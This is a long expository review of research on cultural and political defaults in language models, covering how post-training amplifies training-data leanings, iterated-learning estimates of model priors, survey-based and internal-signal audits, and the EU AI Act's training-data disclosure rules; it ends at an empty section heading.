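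If a training set is 70% Democratic, a model that reproduces its examples accurately would agree with Democrats 70% of the time, so a model that agrees with them 85% of the time has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

On questions that the training had covered in different wording, all the models amplified the imbalance, whichever path they had taken. The amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities, so it did not come only from choosing the most likely answer, which turns a 60% probability of 120 volts into 120 volts every time. It also remained when they mixed in ordinary training tasks. On questions that the training had not covered, the models shifted in the same direction, but less, and the effect levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples.

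The order of training also mattered. The two paths that ended with GRPO amplified less than those that ended with DPO or with fine-tuning alone. GRPO has a model produce several answers and trains it on the differences in their rewards, so the model has little to learn from when it gives the same answer every time.

Reasoning before answering brought the models' agreement close to the proportions in the training set. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers would agree with Democrats about 70% of the time, instead of much more often. This version also included reasoning text written by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may not come only from reasoning before answering.

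Further training did not always remove a model's existing lean. A second round of fine-tuning on a balanced set brought agreement back to about half, however strong the original lean. DPO on balanced data left most of the lean in place, and cancelling it took a clear majority of opposing answers. On some training paths with GRPO, no mix of answers restored the balance. The final training set alone is therefore a poor guide to where a finished model's lean came from.

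Liu and colleagues also tested distillation. They had each model in pairs with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from sets that contained no opinion surveys. One set consisted of school mathematics problems. Smaller models trained on these answers, including models from other families, always took on some of their teacher's leaning. The transfer was weakest for the Qwen model.

This makes distillation a more credible explanation for the American answers of Chinese models. A company that used an American model only to write mathematics solutions might still pass some of that model's values to its own model. But the groups in the experiment were all American, and the researchers deliberately gave the teacher models their leanings, so the result does not show how much any real Chinese model acquired this way.

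### When a model loses the other side

A strong default does little harm if the model drops it when asked. Dierking and colleagues therefore measured both a model's default and its steerability, meaning how reliably it adopts another perspective when told to. They call it default collapse when a model's ordinary answers come to express almost only one perspective.

The researchers' questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, one for each side of a cultural difference, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six differences, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They kept questions about work and family for testing, so that a model could not succeed by memorising a topic. They fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Meta and Google on example answers, and also tried preference-based methods on two of the models.

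Training on example answers overrode the models' default early in the first pass through the data. The models then chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those about work and family, even if they had leaned the other way before. They also became harder to steer as training continued. When the prompt described the opposing principle and told them to follow it even if they would otherwise recommend something else, they increasingly chose the trained side. In the methods that use a reward, a larger β made the models even harder to steer.

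The model might have refused the instruction or lost the ability to identify which answer it called for. To find out, Dierking and colleagues asked the model which of the two actions expressed a given principle. The model's ability to do this, which they call recognition, declined along with steerability. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

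They then took Llama models that had lost nearly all of both abilities and trained them to recognise the two sides. After a little training, recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the default mostly stayed the same. The recognition questions and the steering instructions were worded similarly, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with that kind of prompt.

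The fast recovery also suggests that training had not erased what the models had learned about collectivism. Some could still write arguments for the opposing side after they had stopped choosing it from two options, although more training weakened this ability too. The models may have learned to pick one kind of answer regardless of the question.

This makes wrong answers about a country harder to diagnose. If naming the country doesn't help, the model may know too little about it, but one-sided post-training could also cause the failure in a model that had learned enough from its corpus. In that case, more text about the country would be the wrong remedy, but a short course of recognition training might work. Real post-training combines many aims and is rarely as one-sided as in this experiment, so the loss in released models is probably smaller.

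Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent collapse. Developers choose a target mix of perspectives, and training adds a second penalty for departing from it. The ideal result is a compromise:

p(perspective) ∝ (p without the target)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

Here α ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much weight the target gets. In the earlier example, post-training raised an answer's share from 55% to 98.5%. With an evenly split target and α = 0.5, that share would end at about 89%. In early tests, the method moved models closer to their targets. It suits questions of value better than questions of fact, since a user in London who asks for the emergency number needs to get 999 every time, not 911 half the time.

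### Separating the two sources

The most direct test is to measure the same default in a base model and its post-trained version. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for moral concepts, using the models' internal signals. All seven base models already distinguished the five kinds of moral language in the study, and post-training changed these distinctions in ways that varied by model family. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how models weigh a person's own preferences against the norms of their culture. Post-training moved Llama models, and to a slight degree Qwen models, towards personal preference, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral models towards cultural norms. The cultural effect of post-training evidently differs between companies.

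For factual defaults, researchers should give the base model and the finished one the same unfinished sentences, such as "The voltage of the wall socket is", and compare the probabilities of the possible answers. If 120 volts has a probability of 60% in the base model and 95% in the finished one, post-training has multiplied its odds by almost 13, from 1.5 to 19. If the odds hardly change, the default was already in the base model. None of these studies made this measurement for phone numbers, voltages or tax rules.

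Even a clear result would not show what in the corpus produced the base model's default. For that, researchers would have to train models from scratch with everything the same except the corpus, and then give each the same post-training. Imagine one corpus in which 80% of the relevant text is American and another in which 20% is. The formula predicts these probabilities for an American answer:

| Corpus | Base model | After post-training with no reward gap | After post-training with a gap of 1 at β = 2 |
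|---|---|---|---|
| 80% American | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| 20% American | 20% | 20% | 65% |

In the last column, post-training adds 17 percentage points in one row and 45 in the other, although it multiplies the odds by 7.39 in both. Researchers who looked only at percentages could wrongly conclude that post-training mattered much more for the second model. Using odds, they can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, as long as real training follows the formula reasonably well. Supervised fine-tuning may not follow it, since it could push both models to nearly the same answer and erase most of the difference that came from their pretraining corpora.

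The corpora would need careful filtering, because web pages now include answers written by chatbots. A base model trained on those pages could pick up defaults from another company's post-training, even if nobody deliberately distilled that company's model. Researchers should also repeat the test with a country named in the prompt. Two models might both give 120 volts by default, but only one might switch to 230 when the user mentions Germany.

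## Estimating a prior by feeding answers back as questions

A model's usual answer, such as "120 volts", doesn't show how much more probable it is than the alternatives. Researchers use iterated learning to try to recover the whole prior from answers alone. They turn each answer into the next question and continue until the distribution of answers stops changing.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the sentences of the one before. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) describes a 2007 analysis by Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish. The analysis showed that if every learner applies Bayes' rule with the same prior, the chain of learners ends up reflecting that prior, whatever the first learner heard. Psychologists then began to build such chains to find out what people assume.

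### From one estimate to the next

Suppose we want to know what share of the prices on an unfamiliar website someone expects to be in dollars. Let their prior be Beta(8, 2), a standard distribution over shares between 0 and 1. It works as if they had already seen ten prices, eight of them in dollars, so its mean is 0.8. Each round has three steps:

1. The experimenter generates ten prices, using the current estimate as the chance that each is in dollars.
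2. The participant sees the ten prices, which supposedly come from a new website, and estimates the share in dollars.
3. That estimate replaces the current one.

If k of the ten prices are in dollars, the participant's estimate will average (8 + k)/20, because the prior counts for ten prices and the data for another ten. When the current estimate is θ, k averages 10θ, so

expected next estimate = (8 + 10θ)/20 = 0.4 + 0.5θ

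A chain that starts at 0.1 goes on average to 0.45, then 0.625, then 0.71. Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.8, which the formula leaves unchanged. A chain that starts at 1 also approaches 0.8, going on average to 0.9 and then 0.85.

Repetition helps most when the prior is too weak to show in a single answer. If the participant saw 90 prices per round and nine were in dollars, the estimate would average 0.17, close to the 0.10 in the data. With that much data in every round, the chain would move slowly but still settle at 0.8.

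### Why the chain settles on the prior

The average is only part of a prior. Beta(80, 20) also has a mean of 0.8, but it describes someone much surer that the value is near 0.8. To recover the whole distribution, the experimenter needs participants who sample from their posterior, the probabilities they hold after seeing the data. Such a participant gives one value twice as often as another if they think it is twice as probable, instead of always giving their best guess.

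Imagine a large number of chains whose current estimates already follow the prior. The experimenter generates data from each estimate, so the probability of any particular pair of estimate and data is p(θ) × p(data | θ). By Bayes' rule this equals p(data) × p(θ | data). Replacing each old estimate with a new draw from p(θ | data) therefore leaves the probabilities of the pairs unchanged, and the new estimates follow the prior too:

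the sum, over all possible data, of p(new θ | data) × p(data) = p(new θ)

Once the chains reach the prior, they stay there. They also reach it from other starting points, provided that any estimate can eventually lead to any other. Statisticians call this way of redrawing one quantity at a time a Gibbs sampler and often use it to explore distributions that are hard to calculate directly.

In practice the experimenter runs many chains and collects the last estimate from each. These estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.12 with the Beta(8, 2) prior and 0.04 with the Beta(80, 20) prior.

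### Random rhythms in 15 countries

The human study most relevant to culture used rhythm. In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* (2024), Jacoby, Polak and colleagues tested 923 people in 39 groups, including Tsimane' villagers in Bolivia, drummers in Mali, and university students in several countries. Participants tapped along to a repeating two-second cycle of three clicks with random gaps between them. The average of their taps became the next rhythm, and the chain ended after five rounds.

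A listener who hears gaps of 520, 560 and 920 milliseconds might tap gaps closer to 500, 500 and 1,000, a ratio of 1:1:2. Over several rounds these small errors accumulate and show which rhythms the listener's taps drift towards. The task needs few words, and the experimenters don't have to decide in advance which rhythms matter.

In every group, the final rhythms clustered near ratios of small whole numbers. All the groups had clusters at 1:1:1, which is a steady beat, and at 1:1:2. Other clusters depended on the group, often in line with local music:

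| Rhythm | Where the cluster was especially strong | Link to local music |
|---|---|---|
| 3:3:2 | dancers from Sagele, a village in Mali | prominent in 46% of the excerpts recorded from their repertoire |
| 2:2:3 | traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana | part of the musical tradition in all three |
| 7:2:3 | the groups from Mali | the pattern of a popular dance piece, which drummers recognised as "Maraka" |

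This is better evidence of learning than most of the illusion studies provide, because it is hard to think of anything other than music that would make Malian drummers favour 7:2:3 in particular.

Language is a poor alternative explanation for the differences between groups. The drummers, dancers and students in Mali speak nearly the same languages, but their results differed clearly. Students in Japan and South Korea did not differ significantly from American students, despite speaking different languages. Musical training also seems to matter less than listening, since people who played Western music and non-musicians who had grown up hearing it gave similar results.

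Students and online participants in different countries resembled each other, and Americans, more than the other groups did. Online samples may therefore miss much of the variation between cultures, which is a reason for caution about the online study that found few perceptual differences between Chinese and American adults.

Jacoby and colleagues can't completely rule out that the clusters partly reflect how people move, but Americans gave similar results when they repeated a syllable instead of tapping. When they repeated spoken phrases, the results were completely different, so a person may have separate priors for music and speech. The preference for small whole numbers might be innate, or people might learn it because all music uses these numbers for some other reason. As with the Müller-Lyer illusion, finding the same result everywhere doesn't show whether the cause is inheritance or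 shared experience.

### Asking GPT-4 how long a man will live

Zhu and Griffiths adapted the method to language models by running 100 chains of 12 rounds each with GPT-4. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. Only the question changed from round to round, and the model received no further training.

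The tasks were ones psychologists had already used to estimate human priors this way. GPT-4 predicted lifespans, film earnings, the lengths of poems and films, baking times for cakes and the reigns of Pharaohs. It also judged how strongly a protein affected a gene, and predicted the next 100 flips of a coin after seeing ten.

The most common values were about the same for GPT-4 and people in all six everyday tasks, though Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the distributions by eye because the human results were available only as graphs. The clearest difference was in the reigns of Pharaohs, which people overestimate, apparently because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's estimates were more realistic. A model trained on text about Egyptian history can have a better prior than most people, so matching human estimates doesn't always mean that a model's prior is accurate.

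They also checked whether the recovered priors predicted GPT-4's answers to new questions about genes. For proteins that switch a gene on, predictions from the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's answers, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior that treated every strength as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the flat prior had slightly smaller errors. This is weak support for the method, since the flat prior did almost as well without requiring any measurement.

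The coin results were odder because the chains drifted, as people's chains do, towards coins that almost always land heads or almost always land tails. Taken literally, this means that GPT-4's prior for an ordinary coin is an extreme bias towards heads or tails.

### When a model always gives its best guess

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation for the coins. Given seven heads in ten flips, a model may predict 70 in the next 100 without using any prior. The next ten flips usually won't contain exactly seven heads, so the estimate wanders. Once a sample happens to contain ten heads or none, the model predicts 100 or 0, and the chain stays there. The procedure therefore eventually takes every chain to one extreme or the other, whatever the model's expectations about coins.

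The proof requires learners to sample from their posteriors, and this model doesn't. It always gives the same answer to the same data, even if the software's temperature setting allows variation. The website example shows how much the rule for answering matters:

| How the participant answers | Expected next estimate | Average at rest | Standard deviation at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| samples from the posterior | 0.4 + 0.5θ | 0.8 | 0.12 |
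| always gives the posterior mean | 0.4 + 0.5θ | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| always gives the most probable value | (7 + 10θ)/18 | 0.875 | 0.07 |
| repeats the share in the data | θ | same as the start | chains end at 0 or 1 |

The most probable value after seeing k prices in dollars is (7 + k)/18, which is where the third formula comes from. Setting the next estimate equal to the current one gives 8θ = 7, so the chain settles at 0.875. This is the prior's peak, and it is higher than the mean because Beta(8, 2) is skewed. An experimenter who assumed that the participant was sampling would get both the prior's mean and its spread wrong.

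Cui and Yu propose starting chains from different values and comparing where they settle. If the distribution they settle into depends on where they started, the model isn't sampling from a posterior and the result is not its prior. They ran this test on six models at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini failed it with the coins, because the share of its chains that ended at all heads closely followed the share of heads they started with.

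Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B converged on the same result from every starting point. The two Claude models' priors centred on fair coins, which is much more sensible than the prior Zhu and Griffiths had recovered from GPT-4. All six models passed this convergence check for lifespans. A model can pass on one task and fail on another, so researchers need to repeat the check for each question.

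Passing does not show that the chains have found the prior. GPT-4o's chains settled on coins that always land heads, wherever they started. Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at the all-heads end. The middle two rows of the table would also pass, because those chains reach the same resting point from any start even though the participant never samples.

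Another check would be to ask the same question many times. After seeing ten prices, five of them in dollars, someone with the Beta(8, 2) prior who samples from the posterior would give estimates with a standard deviation of about 0.10, while someone who always gives the posterior mean would answer 0.65 every time. Repeating one question takes little effort, and it would also expose models whose answers vary, but much less than sampling requires.

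### Chains of sentences, colours and faces

An earlier study, *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), examined BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The researchers repeatedly hid a randomly chosen word in a sentence and let the model replace it, until almost nothing of the original sentence remained. Because they had BERT's training corpus, they could compare 5,000 of the resulting sentences with the Wikipedia articles and books in it.

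Words common in the corpus were also common in the new sentences (rank correlation of 0.75). BERT produced slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions. The prior therefore resembled the corpus but did not match it exactly. Post-training cannot explain the resemblance because BERT had only been pretrained.

The chains could also get stuck. Once "Papua New Guinea" appeared, for example, none of its three words was likely to change while the other two remained. Some chains repeated one sentence for thousands of passes, until the researchers added a small chance of blanking out every word and starting again.

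Experiments with colour names give a result closer to the rhythms that all groups shared. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky gave models random systems of invented colour names and used each model's version as the next lesson. The systems became more efficient, as they do when people pass them on, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of solutions found in human languages, while other models settled on simpler systems. An earlier version of the study, *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, reports that the systems also moved closer to patterns found across the world's languages. These chains seem to reveal a bias towards efficient categories more than the habits of any one culture.

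In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) built chains of generated pictures. In each round, a vision-language model saw two versions of a picture that differed in one feature and chose the one that better matched a word such as "trustworthy". The chosen picture went on to the next round. The chains drifted towards glasses for "intelligent" and towards smiles for "trustworthy".

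When the word was "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" or "hardworking", all four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also moved away from faces that an automatic labelling system classified as East Asian. The researchers recovered flatter, less informative priors when they asked for direct ratings or choices on a fixed set of pictures. But the result depends on the picture generator as well as the model, and Cherep and colleagues can't tell whether the preference came from pretraining or post-training.

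The objection about deterministic choices applies here too. For the method to work, a model that rates one picture three times as typical as another should choose the more typical one 75% of the time. If it always chooses that picture, the chain moves to an extreme and a mild preference looks absolute.

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can avoid the chain. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small models random letters and asked how far each letter had been shifted along the alphabet to make a code. Random letters contain no evidence for any shift, so a model without a preference would give all 26 shifts the same probability. One Gemma model strongly favoured a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three.

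They then used questions about people that didn't give enough information to answer. The method measured how often a model answered "unknown" separately from whether its guesses favored the stereotype or its opposite, whereas the usual bias score combines the two. They left out nationality, among other topics, because its answers didn't fit the categories of stereotype, opposite and unknown.

### What a cultural version would need

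Nobody appears to have used iterated learning to measure which country a model assumes. The lifespan task would be an easy place to start, because "a random man" could live anywhere. Researchers could run the chains with no country named, then with Japan, Nigeria, the United States and others. If the chains with no country settled on nearly the same distribution as the American ones and differed from the rest, that would suggest an American default for lifespans. Defaults vary by topic, so researchers would have to repeat the test for other topics.

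Another design would estimate which country the model assumes a user is from. The model would see a weak clue about a user, guess the user's country, and then get a new clue drawn from that country. The experimenter would need to know how common each clue is in each country, and the model's own estimates would need to roughly match those figures. *PriorProbe* (2026), which concerns how individual people read facial expressions, warns that a mismatch can shift where a chain settles.

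Suppose the only choices are the United States and Britain, and the model's prior for the United States is 90%. The clue is whether the user prefers coffee or tea, and the experimenter assumes that 70% of Americans and 40% of Britons prefer coffee. If the model uses the same figures and samples from its posterior, it will name the United States in 90% of rounds once the chain settles. If it uses 90% and 20% instead, that share falls to 82%. The experimenter would then underestimate the model's default because the model has a stronger stereotype about who drinks coffee than the experimenter assumed.

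A model that always named the more probable country would cause a bigger error. The United States would remain more probable even given a preference for tea, so the model would name it in every round, wherever the chain started, and the experimenter would record a default of 100%. Post-training that makes answers more uniform could produce this result even if the base model's prior was moderate, so the chains are worth running on both the base and post-trained models.

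Researchers might also want to know which assumptions go together, such as dollars and Fahrenheit. They could have a model fill in a user's currency, voltage and temperature scale, then redraw one at a time given the other two. This chain could get stuck as BERT's did, because dollars and 120 volts would make Fahrenheit likely, and Fahrenheit would make dollars likely.

A model's answers may be inconsistent with any single set of probabilities. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) shows that a chain can still settle when this happens. It then settles on a compromise between the answers, which the experimenter could mistake for a prior that the model uses.

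To compare models with people, researchers could repeat the rhythm experiment on a model that takes audio. A model that measured the gaps exactly would copy them, so the experimenter would have to blur the timing slightly and ask for the original rhythm. Researchers would learn little about culture from clusters at 1:1:1 and 1:1:2, because every human group had them. The informative rhythms would be 3:3:2, 2:2:3 and 7:2:3. If a model reproduced Malian drumming accurately when asked for it but its chains never settled on 7:2:3, it would have learned the rhythm without its prior favoring it.

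## What an audit of cultural defaults can establish

An audit is a test of a model's defaults that other people can repeat and check. Iterated learning could serve as one, but in most audits researchers give a model survey questions, examine its internal signals or search its training text. Each of these methods can give a precise result that is easy to misread.

### Survey answers that change with the format

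In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that survey results about models' cultures are unreliable. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied the order of the answer options (ascending or descending) and the form of the reply (a number or the option's full text), neither of which changes what a question means.

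On a scale from 0 to 1, countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114. Changes in format often moved a model's answers further than that. Two auditors who listed the same options in opposite orders could therefore match the same model to different countries.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding, based on choices between two outcomes, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some of 11 countries over others. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Neither format settles the question, because a forced choice can make a slight preference look strong, while a neutral answer can hide a preference that affects other tasks.

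Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, had already found this problem with a popular multiple-choice test of political views. Models answered differently when they didn't have to pick an option, and differently again when they could write freely.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* expresses the instability as a ratio for each model and question:

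noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) / (spread between models)

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that the researchers could score. Changing the tone of the instructions also moved one model by 2.4 units on the values map, about the distance between some countries.

However, this ratio tests whether an audit can tell models apart, not whether the models share a default. Suppose the models' average ratings of divorce are all between 7.9 and 8.1 out of 10, with noise of 0.3, and the average in some country is 4. The spread between models is about 0.1, so the ratio is about 3 and the question fails the test. Yet the audit has clearly shown that all the models are far from that country's average. Similarly, in the study itself, every model that the researchers could place on the map was on the self-expression side.

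The results also depend on how the software chooses an answer. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models with national populations by the average squared difference between their answers. Between pairs of countries, this difference ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). For Americans and a Mistral model that reasoned before answering, it was 0.022 when the software sampled the model's answers and 0.188 when it always took the most likely text.

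A model can also match a population's average answers without matching the links between them. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured such links across the whole survey. In the setting where the Mistral model's averages were closest to Americans', the distance between its links and theirs was 1.62 units, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between national populations.

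### How well the answers survive rewording

Some later studies found steadier answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the same political test as Röttger and colleagues. Models' answers to the official statements correlated with their answers to reworded versions at 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the language. Correlations this high rule out random answers but not a consistent shift, because the correlation would be 1 even if rewording moved every answer one point to the right.

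*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded the values described in medical cases and gave the cases to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions changed, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated a case word for word. Many more changed when the researchers reversed the values, for instance by making a patient prefer the other treatment. These models therefore respond to the meaning of a stated value, but the test provides little evidence of what they assume when the prompt states none.

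*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that rewording made a significant difference in 10% of its comparisons, while changing the model's deployment context did so in 37%. The result for wording is reassuring for auditors, but testing a model on its own may not show how it behaves inside a travel app.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the ranking of models stays the same even when their scores change. It gave 20 models 224 short dilemmas, each with two acceptable options. The models chose the more secular or freedom-favouring option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57% when acting as a user's agent. Rankings agreed more than chance would predict across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, with the strongest agreement at the extremes. On the freedom questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, while T-lite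 moved from 19th to 4th.

The order of the options weakens this result. In 129 of the 141 dilemmas that the researchers could classify automatically, the option that counted towards the score came second, and they never swapped the order in the main test. A model that tended to pick the second option would score highly in every role and language, and this tendency would look like a stable value. Didenko and colleagues plan to rerun part of the test in both orders.

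Suppose a model picks the American option 80% of the time when it is listed second and 40% when it is listed first. An audit that uses only one order would report one of these figures. An audit that uses both orders equally often would report an average of 60%, and the 40-point gap would show how much position matters.

Stable answers can still be wrong. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) had a model called JEV answer 24 survey questions as Saudi and American characters, in English and Arabic, using eight formulations of the request. Its 288,000 answers were highly repeatable, and the overall difference between the two nationalities went in the same direction in all eight formulations. But on one dimension, long-term orientation, the difference went in the wrong direction.

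Khan and colleagues' evidence is a good reason not to name the country a model most resembles from one survey format, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that a model has a large cultural lean when that lean appears in many formats.

### Choosing a custom and writing about it

Multiple-choice questions also don't show whether a model would give the same advice in its own words. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,261 scenarios covering 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom in Indonesia is for the host to put it aside and open it later.

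Each model either chose between two actions or wrote its own advice. Two other language models judged whether the written advice matched the custom. They agreed with human judges about 86% of the time.

| Model | Chose the custom, no country given | Wrote it, no country given | Chose it, country given | Wrote it, country given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9% | 43.7% | 75.6% | 58.2% |
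| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 40.4% | 83.7% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 75.9% | 51.9% | 87.3% | 74.5% |

Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models do in open-ended use. Much of the gap could come from guessing, however. If a model knows a share k of the customs and guesses at random on the rest, its multiple-choice score will be

score = k + (1 − k)/2

For Qwen with the country given, a score of 87.3% gives k = 74.6%, almost the same as its 74.5% for written advice. The correction gives 67.4% for Gemma, slightly above its written score, and 51.2% for Llama, below its written score. The correction is rough because a model that doesn't know a custom may follow its default instead of guessing. But the two formats may be measuring much the same knowledge on different scales.

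The written advice also showed a default. When no country was given, the advice matched the customs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries, depending on the model. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points, mainly by improving the advice for the other countries.

The size of the gap depends partly on the test. All the prompts were in English, which is some evidence of an English-speaking user. The customs came from the Cultural Atlas, a website hosted by the Australian broadcaster SBS. A guide for Australian readers may focus on customs that differ from their own, which would widen the gap.

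### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look for a default there. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* did this with Google's Gemma-2-9B and two other models, using 4,334 statements about 22 countries.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They kept the features that were most informative about which country a statement described. One feature, for olives and olive oil, was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. To profile what was distinctive about each country, they averaged the activity of these features over the statements about it and subtracted the average for all countries.

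They then gave Gemma creative writing prompts that mentioned no country and matched each answer to the closest profile. The United States was closest for 33.1% of answers and the United Kingdom for 26.9%.

These figures are shares of closest matches, and every answer had to match some country, even if it contained nothing cultural. England, Scotland and the United Kingdom each had a profile, while Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia had none. Running the method on text without cultural content, such as instructions for long division, would show how often it labels text American without any basis.

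To steer the model, the researchers added a country's distinctive features to its internal activity as it wrote:

new activity = old activity + α × (direction for the target country)

Two language models compared steered answers to prompts that didn't name the country with unsteered answers to prompts that did. They judged the steered answer more faithful to the country's culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. Steering did best for Thailand, where it won 19 of 25 comparisons, but for Egypt it won only 5 and lost 11. The researchers chose the steering strength, α, for each country by looking for a value that scored better than naming the country, so the comparison may favour steering.

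The results suggest that Gemma contains more information about some cultures than its ordinary answers include, but they don't show that the features cause its cultural default. Similarly, adding "I am from Thailand" to a prompt changes a model's answers, but the absence of that sentence doesn't explain why the model otherwise tends to give American answers.

To test whether the American features cause the default, researchers could suppress them and check whether American answers became less common. As a control, they would suppress unrelated features that were equally active. A clear result would show which features contribute to the default, but not whether those features came from pretraining or post-training.

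Arif and colleagues tested a possible cause of a different failure by blocking it. They gave models a country's name along with a false claim about its customs, and the models usually followed the claim. In a test sample, Llama's advice matched the real custom only 18% of the time. The rate rose to 58%, about the same as without the false claim, when the researchers prevented everything after the user's message, including the answer, from drawing directly on that claim. Information about the custom was still in Llama but had not been used, so finding cultural knowledge inside a model is not enough to show that it affects the answers.

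Their measurements also show that naming the United States changed the internal state of all three models less than naming any other country did, as we would expect if the United States were already their default.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, combined internal measurements with the survey approach. They turned survey questions into dilemmas. Instead of asking how important religion is, they asked whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They randomly varied which option was A and which was B, and read the model's probabilities for the two letters directly:

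score = p(chosen pole) / (p(chosen pole) + p(opposite pole))

The "chosen pole" is the option that represents more secular or more self-expressive values. This method gives a score even when a model would refuse to answer, as Llama did for up to 30% of the direct survey questions. The score can be misleading when both options are unlikely. If their probabilities are 3% and 1%, the score is 0.75, although the model would almost certainly have written something else.

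Dang and colleagues gave the dilemmas to 65 Vietnamese people, who also answered the original survey questions. Their answers to the dilemmas and the survey were significantly related for six of the ten topics, so it is less clear that the dilemmas measure the intended value for the other four. When the researchers steered three small models along one of two value dimensions, the models also moved along the other, which is correlated with the first among people. Steering may therefore change more than the intended dimension, which makes it even harder to identify a single feature as the source of a default.

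### What a search of the corpus can add

When developers release their training data, an auditor can search it for exact phrases, compare how often different countries appear and trace a model's answers to documents, as Li and colleagues did with OLMo-7B. This shows what the model could have learned but not what it did learn, and counts can suggest the wrong default, as they did for units of speed. The auditor would also need the post-training data, because post-training can enlarge a small bias.

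Most commercial developers don't release their data, but the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers must post the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model by the time it goes on the EU market. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the official template for the summary supports the enforcement of copyright and data protection law. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, describes the template as a minimum that requires less detail about material such as licensed data.

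An auditor can learn something about a provider's sources from a summary of the training data, but can't use it to count how often 911 follows "in an emergency, dial" or to determine whether a larger share of Indian text would have changed the model's answers.

The duty to publish took effect in August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The amendment that delayed other parts of the Act did not change these dates, according to the law firm Cooley. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

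### Whose answers count as correct

An auditor can look up a country's emergency number but needs a different kind of reference for customs and values. Surveys go out of date, and a national average may describe few people in the country. A guide such as the Cultural Atlas reflects its editors' choices about which customs to mention.

Even with a good survey, the distance between a model's answers and a country's average can be misleading. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave similar answers for every country, close to the middle of the scale on nearly all dimensions. Such a model looks well aligned with any country whose average is near the middle, even though it doesn't distinguish that country from the others. An audit should therefore also check whether the model's answers vary with the real differences between countries, as Eriksson and colleagues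 did with everyday norms.

A neutral default is harder to define. The steering study measured bias as the departure from an even split between its 22 countries, or about 4.5% each. By that standard, Scotland should come up as often as India. Weighting countries by population would instead give the United States about 4% and India about 18%. If a third of the product's users are American, a 33% share of American answers would match the users but be 28 points too high by the even-split standard.

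A model that assumed each country in proportion to its share of users would still give many individuals the wrong answer. Wang and Suresh recommend that the model ask for the location or state which place its answer covers, which avoids having to favour one country. An auditor who adopts this recommendation can fault a model for assuming any country without saying so, at least where a wrong answer would be harmful.

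### A protocol for one question

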